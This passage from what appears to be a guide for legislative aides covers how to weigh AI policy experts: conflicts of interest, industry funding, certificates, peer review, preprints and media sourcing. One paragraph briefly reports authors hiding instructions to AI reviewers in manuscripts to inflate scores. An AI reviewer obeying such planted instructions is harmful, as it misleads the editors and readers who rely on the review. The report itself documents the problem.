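*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials need some technical fluency even to ask useful questions about AI. Von Knebel observed that most of that knowledge is inside the companies. Their employees have seen failed training runs and unpublished test results. They also have salaries, often shares, and usually a contract that limits what they can disclose.

By Goldman's ratio, a company policy director's claim that a testing rule is unworkable is very weak evidence if the director would probably say the same about a workable rule. An engineer at the same company who says its safety tests miss dangerous abilities gives much stronger evidence, because an employee has little reason to say that unless it is true.

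It isn't always obvious what a company wants. A large developer may favour a costly rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford, and a warning about how powerful AI is can also serve as advertising. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who doubts companies that lobby for regulation should also doubt those that lobby against it, and should ask who gains from accusing others of chasing profit. Before deciding that a company is speaking against its own interest, an aide should therefore work out how the policy would affect the company's profits and its competitors.

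### Industry influence on research

Company employees have an obvious interest, but an academic with a company grant may look independent. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies can shape what science finds about their products without any fraud. The companies hold the data, decide which internal studies to publish and choose which outsiders to work with. They can also fund researchers whose honest methods happen to produce convenient results, which the paper calls industrial selection. In heart research, for example, drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent in the field.

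Funders can support experts because of views the experts already hold, a process known as industrial selection. This makes it less useful to ask whether a funder tells an expert what to say, since the expert can truthfully answer no and still have received the grant because of those views. An aide then has no reason to doubt the expert's honesty, but should give less weight to the number of experts on that side, because the money has helped to increase it.

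In one example, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, used a looser statistical standard to measure the company's benefits to well-being than Meta and academics used in a study of the 2020 US election. The election study found that votes for Donald Trump fell 2.6 percent when people left Facebook, a result that chance alone would produce about 1.5 percent of the time. After the team corrected for having run many tests, the result no longer counted as significant, though it would have passed the test Meta had applied to benefits. The correction is good practice, so the fair criticism is that Meta used a looser standard for benefits.

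Bak-Coleman and colleagues' AI case is Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher who lost her job after refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models. They say Google fired her, while Google has said she resigned. Most of their other cases come from social media, tobacco and medicine. The article's argument relies on selected examples, so it shows how influence can work but not how common it is.

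Three months later, the same team published *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. The team searched public records for authors who had worked for, received money from or published with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period that each journal's disclosure rules cover. They found such ties for 49 percent of the articles, although readers could identify a link from the article itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties.

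Most of the 1,210 authors had no industry ties. The 10 percent with the most industry support accounted for 79 percent of all such support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with six or more of the articles almost always had industry ties, so an aide who looks for the most prominent person in such a field is likely to find someone linked to the industry. Industry-linked articles also got about twice as much attention on average as the others, including more references in policy documents.

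In this study, a joint paper with a company employee counts as a tie even if no money changed hands, and joint papers were the most common kind. A tie does not show that a finding is wrong, and articles with ties may have attracted attention because companies have better data. Public sources contained only 14 percent of the years of company funding that the team found on editors' CVs. The study covers social media, but three of its four companies also develop leading AI models.

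Researchers who have worked with Meta disagree with their critics about how much the company's control matters. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, written by critics, argues that other researchers cannot properly replicate findings that rely on a platform's own classification of content. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want academics to stop working with companies, because the companies have data that academics cannot otherwise get.

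### Industry influence on policy

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles for examples of corporate influence on AI rules. Regulatory capture means that an industry influences the bodies overseeing it to favour its own interests. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 ways this can happen, from lobbying and private meetings to funding research and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two researchers then read each of 100 articles and labelled every example. Of the 249 they recorded, the most common were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting round existing laws. The justification that appeared most often in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

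The 249 examples do not measure influence, and Birhane and colleagues say they cannot link any of these tactics to a change in the rules. They took 75 of the articles from Reuters and the other 25 from a set about capture that researchers had already collected. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of that smaller group but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the choice of articles strongly affected the results. On their first reading, the two researchers chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped examples they could not agree on, but another pair might have settled them differently. Some labels, such as "playing victim", also require a judgement about motives or reasonableness.

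For an aide vetting individuals, the list is more useful than the total. It includes the revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates. Birhane and colleagues mention Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital transition who became a shareholder and adviser at the AI company Mistral. They found ten revolving-door cases in the articles, and in four of them a public official held a stake in a company while in office. An aide should therefore ask about the interests of both the experts and the officials who choose them.

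### Foundations and trade money

Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency. They acknowledge that the lab that led their study receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and other philanthropic funders. Foundations can choose researchers who share their concerns just as companies can, so an aide who discounts industry-funded work for that reason cannot consistently treat foundation money as neutral.

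Many AI safety groups rely on donors who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Those donors have a reason to support researchers who take the danger seriously, and a small group may depend on one donor for most of its income. A researcher there who came to think the danger remote might have trouble renewing a grant. But a donor usually has no product whose sales depend on the result, and cannot cut off outsiders' access to data as a company can. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence on funding from industries such as drugs, tobacco and soft drinks, which does not show how much foundation funding influences research.

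Think tanks that take money from companies or trade associations have the same interest as a lobby group, but their names may not show it. At the House hearing in May 2025, it was obvious whom the US Chamber of Commerce represented. Two other witnesses came from the R Street Institute and the AI Now Institute, whose names don't indicate who funds them. The committee could have asked both how much of their income comes from their largest funder, whether that funder has a stake in the bill, whether funders may see drafts, and when they last published something a major funder disliked. A clear example of such a publication is better evidence of independence than a statement that the institute is independent.

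### Private certificates

Some candidates will have a certificate in AI governance, such as the AI Governance Professional certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that runs exams and training. According to the IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024), the certificate is for people who work in areas such as compliance, risk management, law and data science, and covers responsible practice at every stage of developing an AI system. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 85 count toward the score, and about 30 percent of the questions relate to case studies. The pass mark is 300 on a scale from 100 to 500, and a board sets how many correct answers that requires. In 2024, the first attempt cost $649 for members and $799 for others.

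The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certification. The certification still had no entry requirements in 2026, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained*, a guide from Training Camp, which sells exam preparation. The handbook describes the exam as a test of "professional competence and experience", but candidates need no experience to take it, and a multiple-choice exam cannot show whether they have any. Holders must renew every two years by paying a fee, which membership covers, and earning 20 education credits. They can earn some credits by listening to AI podcasts, and they report most outside activities themselves, subject to random audits.

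Passing the exam shows that a candidate knew the field's vocabulary and main rules that day, which is enough to rule out the least prepared. A company hiring someone to run its compliance programme might reasonably ask for the certificate. It tells a legislator almost nothing about whether someone can judge if a safety test works or if a court would uphold a rule, because candidates do not have to test a model or draft a law. Not having the certificate is no evidence against anyone, since the exam is recent and voluntary. The same goes for the rival certificates that ISACA, another professional association, sells.

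### What to ask, where to look and what to do

An aide can send the same written questions to every candidate before anyone gets an invitation, including candidates the chair already likes. The UN similarly asks members of its scientific panel on AI to disclose conflicts. Five years is a reasonable period, since *Nature* looks back three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five. The questions should cover:

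- salaries, fees, grants, and shares or options in any AI company
- joint papers with company staff, and free use of a company's data, models or computing power
- the employer's largest funders and the share of its income that each provides
- agreements that stop the person from disclosing information or criticising a former employer
- job offers now under discussion
- which of the studies the person cites came from their own employer or funder

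The aide should then check the answers, because people often leave things out. Mesa's *Most Medical Papers Didn’t Disclose Industry Payments* describes an analysis of 62 clinical trial reports from two leading medical journals, which found that 81 percent of the authors had not disclosed industry payments. A full CV is the best place to start, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues could find little of editors' company funding elsewhere. The aide can compare it with the funding and acknowledgement lines in the person's papers, with OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and with the lists of grants and fellowships that some companies publish. A US think tank or charity may name its donors in its annual report. Its public tax return usually does not name them, but private foundations list the grants they make in their own returns. Lobbying registers in Washington and Brussels show which organisations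 have paid to influence a law.

If a disclosure is missing, it makes sense to ask again before assuming dishonesty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found authors who thanked a company for funding but declared no competing interests, and attributed this more to the field's loose habits than to deceit.

How policymakers should treat an expert's conflict of interest depends on the expert's role and on whether others can check what the expert says. If a law professor who had a Google grant four years ago explains how courts treat liability, policymakers need only give the opinion less weight, because other lawyers can check it. They should reduce the weight further if the professor also recommends the policy Google wants.

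An engineer who knows things that outsiders cannot see should testify alongside a second witness who has enough technical knowledge to contradict the engineer and no stake in the same result. The second witness could be an outside tester or a former employee who no longer holds shares. An engineer from a rival company may share the industry's interest, and a campaigner may not be able to judge the engineer's technical claims.

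It makes sense to exclude people whose decisions would affect their own money, such as a panel member who owns shares in a company that the panel's rule would cover. It also makes sense to exclude anyone who hides an interest when asked directly. But in social media research, excluding everyone with any tie would remove half of the articles in the leading journals and almost all of the most published authors. In AI, it could leave a panel with nobody who has worked on the most advanced systems.

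Disclosing a witness's interest may not be enough to make an audience allow for it. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports three small experiments on nonpolitical subjects. People trusted a source less when it lacked expertise in the subject, but a vested interest mattered mainly to a group of Australian psychology students. An aide should therefore tell members what an interest implies for particular claims, and decide how to treat it before reading the testimony. Güngör and colleagues found that participants thought a researcher's training more relevant when they agreed with the researcher, so an aide who decides afterwards is likely to go easier on witnesses whose conclusions the committee likes.

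## What peer review, preprints and conference papers show

Publications are the closest thing on a CV to a test of knowledge, because people in the field have often had to approve them. In machine learning, the amount of approval varies widely. A CV entry for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, may refer to a paper that reviewers read and scored or to a talk that the organisers invited. A paper on arXiv, the free online archive where much AI research first appears, may not have been reviewed.

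### From preprint to conference

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Journals can take six months to two years to do this, according to Suh, Bang and Han's *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025). Machine learning researchers mostly publish at annual conferences instead, especially NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Conferences are quicker, but still slow for a field that changes monthly. In its *Call For Papers 2026*, NeurIPS set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for decisions, ahead of a conference in December.

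Many authors post a paper on arXiv as a preprint, and colleagues read it, cite it and build on it while the reviewers are still working. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, has been on arXiv since October 2023. A journal later accepted it, and it is one of 88 journal papers that NeurIPS (2026) listed for presentation at that year's conference. A legislator's aide who waited for the conference would have seen it three years after it was posted.

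### What "a NeurIPS paper" can mean

NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page has separate calls for main-track papers, evaluations and datasets, position papers, tutorials, competitions and workshops. People can list any of these on a CV under the conference's name, and outsiders easily confuse them.

| Entry on the CV | Who approved it, and on what basis | Recent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Main-track paper | Reviewers who read and scored the full paper | 5,290 of 21,575 accepted in 2025 |
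| Position paper | Reviewers who judged an argument for a point of view | 40 of about 500 eligible papers accepted in 2025 |
| Workshop paper | The organisers of that workshop, by their own rules | Varies by workshop |
| Tutorial | Organisers who judged a proposal and the presenters' expertise | 19 of 62 proposals accepted in 2026 |
| Invited talk | Organisers who chose the speaker | 13 speakers in 2026 |
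| Journal-track paper | A journal's reviewers, before the conference | 88 papers in 2026 |

NeurIPS accepted 24.5 percent of main-track submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML accepted about 27 percent that year and ICLR about 32 percent.

Workshops cause the most confusion because NeurIPS reviews the proposals for them but not the papers presented there. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals after at least two reviewers had assessed each one, partly on the quality of its organisers and speakers. Each workshop then issues its own call for papers. A workshop paper can be excellent, and workshops are a good place to find new work, but the 24.5 percent figure does not apply to workshop papers. Institutions often count workshop and main-conference papers together. MCML (2026), a machine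 learning centre in Munich, announced that its researchers had 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026. It explained that 94 were main-conference papers and 16 were workshop papers, but a biography that quotes the total may leave that out.

Position papers matter more for AI governance than for most of machine learning, because papers that propose policies usually report no experiments. In 2025, reviewers accepted a smaller share of position papers than of main-track papers. But they judged whether an argument deserved discussion, so acceptance does not mean they agreed with it or tested its premises.

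NeurIPS now asks authors to write a plain-language summary of up to 150 words for each accepted paper, intended partly for journalists and policymakers (NeurIPS, 2026). These summaries should help an aide find relevant papers, but authors have an incentive to make their results sound important.

### How much acceptance depends on luck

In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees separately review the same set of papers, about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about 23 percent of them. Again, roughly half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its review.

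Some disagreement is inevitable when a committee can accept only one paper in four. Two committees that each chose a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about 37.5 percent of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The real committees disagreed less than that, but still often. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the papers' citations. Higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

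A main-track conference paper is decent evidence that its authors can do competent research. A single rejection means very little, and so does the difference between a candidate with one accepted paper and a candidate with none. A long run of accepted papers on one subject is much harder to explain by luck.

Both experiments are now old, and NeurIPS received more than twice as many submissions in 2025 as in 2021. A newer study, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), compares individual reviews instead of decisions, using 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers in the journal *Nature Communications*. On average, an ICLR reviewer raised 27 percent of the weaknesses that the same paper's other reviewers raised, and a *Nature Communications* reviewer raised 14 percent. An AI model matched the weaknesses, and editors often choose reviewers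 with different expertise, so the low overlap is not all error. Still, a different set of reviewers would have sent the authors a largely different list of faults.

Reviewers also judge papers partly by who wrote them. In a footnote to *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) cites an experiment in which referees assessed the same paper under different bylines. When the paper listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent when it listed no author and 65 percent when it listed only a junior co-author. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, but a reviewer who has seen the preprint knows them anyway. An aide who uses peer review to check an expert's reputation is therefore relying partly on that reputation.

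### One preprint that collapsed, and two that held up

In November 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint about a large American company that had supposedly given an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists. The student reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, praised the work in *The Wall Street Journal*, and *Nature* and other publications covered it.

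In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked the two economists how the technology worked and why he had never heard of such a lab. They could not resolve his doubts, so they took them to MIT. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

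Peer review might not have prevented this. The student had submitted the paper to a leading economics journal, and referees generally assume that an author's data exist. The economists could judge whether the statistics made sense, but the question was also about materials science, so it was a hybridized question in Ballantyne's sense. Someone from materials science saw the problem. The press coverage added little independent evidence, since many of the journalists relied on the same paper and the same two economists. In an AI governance debate, an official who wanted a figure for how much AI speeds up research could easily have used the one in this paper.

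Other preprints have held up without being accepted by a journal or conference. The mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Specialists spent several years checking it and found it correct. In 2019 researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington posted RoBERTa, an improved way of training a language model, and ICLR rejected it. The researchers had released the code and the trained model, so anyone could test the results, and RoBERTa became one of the most widely used language models of its time.

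Perelman's readers could follow every step of the proof, and RoBERTa's users could run the model, but outsiders could not examine the materials lab. For a policymaker, whether others can check a preprint and have done so is better evidence of its reliability than whether it has passed peer review. The experts who write the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on AI risks that about thirty governments support, also accept sources without peer review, judging them on originality, impact and how openly the authors describe their methods and limits.

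### What people cite to regulators

Preprints reach government in large numbers. When a US agency plans a rule, it usually opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can send written comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the citations in comments from 40 dockets on AI at ten federal agencies. The team began with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with mass mailings and supplementary files, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the citations and compared its output with 107 documents that people had labelled by hand.

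The team then estimated how many sources each type of commenter cites in a comment of the same, typical length.

| Commenter | Estimated citations |
|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation, and the differences among the other four groups were too small to be reliable. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal and government sources much more than the companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms speak from experience and their associations argue in the terms regulators use.

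Commenters cited research articles 4,451 times, and 1,867 of those citations (41.9 percent) were to preprints that had not passed peer review at the time. The share ranged from 26 percent for trade associations to 51 percent for civil society organisations, but the differences disappeared once the team allowed for comment length and for some organisations commenting many times. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 (43.5 percent) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The rest were not necessarily bad, since some were too recent to have finished review and some authors never submit their work.

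Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited work by their own organisation. More than half of the 779 commenters did so at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8 percent of the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so heavy self-citation was not confined to one sector. Citing one's own work can be reasonable, since the person who ran an experiment may know it best. But if one organisation cites its own reports in comments on ten dockets, a regulator should still count the ten comments as one source.

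Tran and colleagues found that 40 percent of universities' citations to research articles were to their own work, compared with 16 percent of businesses' citations. This conflicts with their statement in the discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it was still in preprint, compared with 39 percent for universities. That comparison included only 117 business self-citations, and the team treats it as something to investigate further.

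Von Knebel worried about information capture, in which companies could overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues find little sign of this in written comments, but companies can also reach regulators through lobbying and private meetings, which leave no reference lists to examine.

The team also applies the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an issue advocate, whose advice narrows the choices toward a preferred policy, and an honest broker, whose advice sets out or widens the range of choices. They describe civil society organisations as honest brokers because these groups cited every type of source more than businesses did, and businesses as issue advocates because they cited less. This interpretation is generous, because the data do not record which policies commenters recommended or why they cited their sources. A campaign group can cite forty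 studies that all support the ban it wants, and a small company can describe both sides of a rule without citing anything.

The study also does not measure whether the citations changed anything, and many of the dockets have not led to a rule. It cites earlier work on 854 federal rules, which found that agencies did not change the binding text about two-thirds of the times they mentioned a comment.

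### What the 5 and 40 percent figures count

Tran and colleagues compare their 41.9 percent with a study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne (2025), in which preprint citation rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024. They describe it as a study of AI policy documents, which suggests laws, strategies and agency reports, but Suh and Byrne write about academic papers on AI policy.

According to the first version, which Suh wrote with Bang and Han and later withdrew, they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy" and counted those that cited at least one arXiv preprint. They say they did not study official policy documents. In their yearly tables, the share of papers citing a preprint rose from 2.8 to 37.8 percent in the United States, from 4.8 to 38.4 percent in Europe and from zero to 42.2 percent in South Korea. The rise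 was not steady, since the American share had been 50.4 percent in 2023. The figures need caution because the text and tables disagree in places. For Europe in 2024, for example, the text gives 48.1 percent.

The two studies also measure different things. Suh and colleagues measure the share of papers that cite at least one preprint, while Tran and colleagues measure the share of references that are preprints. If every paper in a field had 50 references and one was a preprint, the first method would give 100 percent and the second 2 percent. Both studies arrived at about 40 percent by coincidence, so the match doesn't show that regulators' files and academic papers rely on preprints equally. But both show that someone who ignored all preprints would miss much of what AI policy specialists read.

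### When writing becomes cheap

AI has made papers much easier to produce. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), an article in *Science*, links researchers' adoption of language models to increases in their output of 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv (a biology archive) and 60 percent on SSRN (an archive popular with social scientists and lawyers). The link may not be causal, since people who were about to write more may also have adopted the tools sooner. But the number of papers on a CV, which was never a strong signal of expertise, is now a weaker one.

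On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that it would no longer post review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Until then, moderators had decided case by case. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results. In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month.

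Under these rules, a position paper on AI governance posted to arXiv's computer science section after October 2025 should have passed some form of review, whereas an earlier one may have had none. Authors can still post elsewhere, and a new empirical paper on arXiv still needs no peer review. The cap limits each person to two submissions a month, which is more than most careful researchers write, and it involves no check of the papers themselves.

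The NeurIPS conference required humans to write the text of its 2026 position papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. It said it would request evidence of substantial human involvement for 123 submissions, or 12.7 percent. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), which covers 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers, found that journals' policies had not slowed the growth of AI-assisted writing.

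Reviewers use AI too. Fichtl and colleagues checked the rules at 63 leading AI conferences in May 2026. Thirteen banned reviewers from using AI, 32 allowed it for some purposes and 17 had no policy. The other, AAAI, had given every main-track submission a clearly labelled AI review. Medical journals were stricter, with 28 of 48 banning reviewers from using AI.

The team also had three models review the 50 ICLR papers. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two models with publicly available weights, Llama 4 and Qwen3, gave 7.9. GPT-5's scores correlated moderately with the human scores, while the other two models scored accepted and rejected papers almost identically. The test favours the humans, because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. All three models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. In late 2026,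 however, "peer reviewed" can mean that a person read the paper closely or that a hurried reviewer pasted in a model's opinion, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Authors have also learned to exploit AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cites cases of authors hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. It also cites experiments in which authors could raise a paper's score without improving its evidence. The survey found much less evidence about how authors respond once conferences introduce new controls.

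Kuhle uses a mathematical model to study how readers respond when papers become easy to write. Each author has a reputation, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it or check it. Suppose the reader gains 1 from using a correct result, loses 2 from using a wrong one, and spends effort *c* on checking. Checking is better than ignoring when the author's reputation is at least *c*, and better than trusting when it is at most 1 − *c*/2. If *c* is 0.2, the reader checks papers by authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9. As papers multiply and readers have less attention to spare, *c* rises. When *c* is 0.5, the reader checks only authors between 0.5 and 0.75, ignores those below and trusts those above. When it reaches two-thirds, the reader checks nobody.

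Kuhle does not test the model against data, but an aide with a week to read 200 documents will recognise the situation. Unknown researchers lose their chance of being read, and well-known ones escape scrutiny, which is how the MIT preprint got as far as it did. Kuhle adds that the effect reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

Kuhle shows that asking an AI model to summarise the literature can fail when too many papers rely on AI themselves. Suppose that careful papers are right 80 percent of the time, independently of one another, and that the rest all repeat one AI model's answer. If that answer is wrong, most papers are still right as long as AI-dependent papers make up less than 37.5 percent of the total. Above that share, a summary of the majority view repeats the AI's mistake. Goldman's point about followers therefore applies to papers as well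 as people.

### Should NeurIPS speak for the field?

If individual papers are uncertain signals, policymakers might prefer to hear what researchers agree on. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), a researcher at Stanford, argues that nobody provides this. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report pulls it together well, but it mostly records agreement that already exists. Bommasani wants NeurIPS to organise the process of reaching agreement, starting with pilots. He thinks that other conferences are narrower or less well known, and that the international AI summits depend too much on politics. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at one summit in 2023 about the full range of AI risks, while her successor, J.D. Vance, told another in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

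The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and a balance of regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors argue until they agree instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in fixed terms tied to probabilities and record dissenting views.

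Bommasani expects two objections, that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is outside NeurIPS's role. The IPCC's methods are a reasonable answer to the first, because they were designed for people who disagree. Knowing clearly where specialists disagree would help a legislator almost as much as a consensus. In reply to the second, Bommasani points out that NeurIPS already reviews the ethics of submitted papers.

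Industry influence is a harder problem. Bommasani acknowledges that companies help fund NeurIPS, send many of its attendees and have people among its leaders. He believes the conference could manage this influence much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook's rules cover ties such as recent co-authors, former supervisors and employers, and they work by finding a reviewer who has no tie to the author. That is possible for one paper, but it would be much harder for a question such as whether to license the largest models, because many attendees work, or hope to work, for the companies that would need the licences.

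Bommasani judges legitimacy by whether the participants are scientists and whether scientists can easily take part. But most NeurIPS attendees are experts in machine learning, which is only part of what AI policy needs. The IPCC has separate working groups on physical science, on impacts and on ways of limiting climate change, and chooses authors from many disciplines. To do the same, NeurIPS would have to recruit most of the lawyers, economists and security specialists from outside, and its ability to attract machine learning researchers would then matter less.

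In a paper written before the UN created its own scientific panel on AI, Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to build a consensus can do harm by splitting the experts between them. That warning now counts against his own proposal unless NeurIPS limits itself to technical questions its members can answer. NeurIPS gave the paper an oral presentation in 2025, a distinction for the author, but accepting a position paper does not commit the conference to its ideas.

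## How journalists choose experts, and what media presence shows

Reporters have often read nothing by the experts they quote, whereas a conference reviewer should read a paper before accepting it. Reporters may have only an hour to find someone, and policymakers who then see the name in the news may assume that somebody has checked the person's expertise.

### Finding someone before the deadline

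A reporter with a few hours to cover a new AI model can find an expert fastest by searching earlier coverage and calling someone other reporters have quoted. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, Jon Kåre Time (2025) reviews research on how journalists choose sources and reports that one of the biggest factors is whether other journalists have already used the same expert. Time, a Norwegian journalist, wrote the paper as a fellow of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, which posted it in March 2026.

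The other routes mostly lead to people who want publicity, or whose employers do. University press offices suggest their own academics, usually ones who have agreed to take calls. Expert directories list people who signed up or whose employers entered them. On social media, a reporter can easily find people with opinions about a new model, but those still testing it may not have posted yet. Public relations firms also offer commentators to reporters. Time notes that national newspapers in Britain quoted some of these commentators who turned out to have false credentials, to supply AI-generated quotes or not to exist.

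Reporters then choose among the people they can reach. According to earlier research that Krause and Gilles (2026) summarise in *Expertise as contingency-reduction*, reporters want someone who answers the phone, can appear at short notice and isn't too nervous. They value knowledge and a prestigious employer, but also direct answers, a willingness to predict and few caveats. The preference for few caveats is a problem if Collins and Evans are right that the most certain scientists tend to be one step removed from the research.

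Sometimes a reporter already has a conclusion and needs an expert to say it. The Danish political scientist Erik Albæk found that this can be a big factor in which expert the reporter chooses, because norms of objectivity discourage reporters from stating the conclusion themselves. If the first expert disagrees, the reporter can call another without readers knowing.

In a Danish study that Time describes, Laursen and Trapp phoned the press officers of 55 interest groups, who said that publishing surveys and reports got them into the news as sources of expertise. The researchers doubted this, since reporters are supposed to prefer neutral sources. But in the three newspapers they studied, think tanks and campaigning organisations together made more than half of the appearances. Independent researchers almost never referred to their own research, and they argued for some cause in over half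 of their appearances. Think tank staff usually did cite evidence, though it came from their own organisation. An aide reading a news story therefore can't assume that the professor is neutral and the think tank partisan.

### Judging at second hand

Reporters can rarely test a technical claim, so they judge the person making it. The Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism’s growing problem with expertise*, Time's short version of the paper, calls these second-order judgements. Reporters base them on much the same clues that Goldman lists for novices.

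The media scholar Matt Carlson argues that journalists use quotations as a form of evidence. The source carries the burden of proving the claim, and the reporter only has to show who said it. When a story attributes a statement about AI to an expert, the reporter is often vouching only that the expert said it.

Several distinctions in Time's paper would help an aide as much as a reporter. One is between two rankings that people easily confuse. Journalists informally rank sources in a "hierarchy of credibility", with university researchers at the top and campaign groups and think tanks lower down. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's "hierarchy of expertise" instead ranks people by their access to the evidence and their ability to use it. Lay people are at the bottom, followed by people trained in related fields, active researchers whom their peers cite, and finally the leaders of the field.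 A law professor commenting on how language models work would rank near the top of the first hierarchy and well down the second.

The philosopher Christoph Jäger distinguishes quacks, who wrongly believe they are competent, from charlatans, who know they are not. Michel Croce adds the rogue expert, who has real training and perhaps a fine career but no longer matches the confidence of their claims to the evidence. His examples include Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV and later supported homeopathy. Checking a CV can catch a charlatan who has made up a job, but probably not a quack or a rogue expert.

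Anderson thinks that lay people should follow the scientific consensus and suspend judgement where there is none. Vanessa Schipani, a philosopher and former fact-checker, replies that science seldom reaches a firm consensus in time for a policy decision, so this advice would leave officials with nobody to trust on most of the questions they face. She would trust scientists who respond to contrary evidence and can explain the values behind their advice. Her view suits AI governance better, because specialists disagree about so much of it. But K. R. Harris points out that promoters of conspiracy theories are often very good at answering objections, and that real experts sometimes refuse to debate them.

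Time says that his paper offers no solutions, but it does collect questions for reporters to ask, several of them Schipani's:

- What is your area of expertise, and does this question fall within it?
- Which findings or data, if any, support the claim?
- How certain are you, and on what evidence?
- Why do you prefer this explanation to the competing ones?
- What evidence would change your mind, and is anyone looking for it?
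- Which harms worried you most when you decided that the evidence was strong enough?

A reporter who asks the last question lets readers see when a disagreement is partly about values. Two researchers can read the same test results, make no technical mistakes, and still disagree about whether to delay an AI model, because one is more afraid of releasing a dangerous model and the other of holding back a useful one. Collins and Evans would leave such value judgments to the public and its representatives.

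Reporters also have an advantage over most novices because many experts will talk to them. Kai Kupferschmidt, who covers infectious diseases for *Science*, told *Time* that he calls people until he stops hearing anything new. He can't say which of ten virologists is the best, but he can find ten whom the field respects and ask what they think of a claim one of them has made. Zvi Reich, a journalism scholar in Israel, wants reporters to do this systematically by choosing a standing "shadow board" of specialists for each subject they cover and consulting it before deciding whether there is a story. A committee's staff could do the same for AI, and would have more time than reporters do to choose the members.

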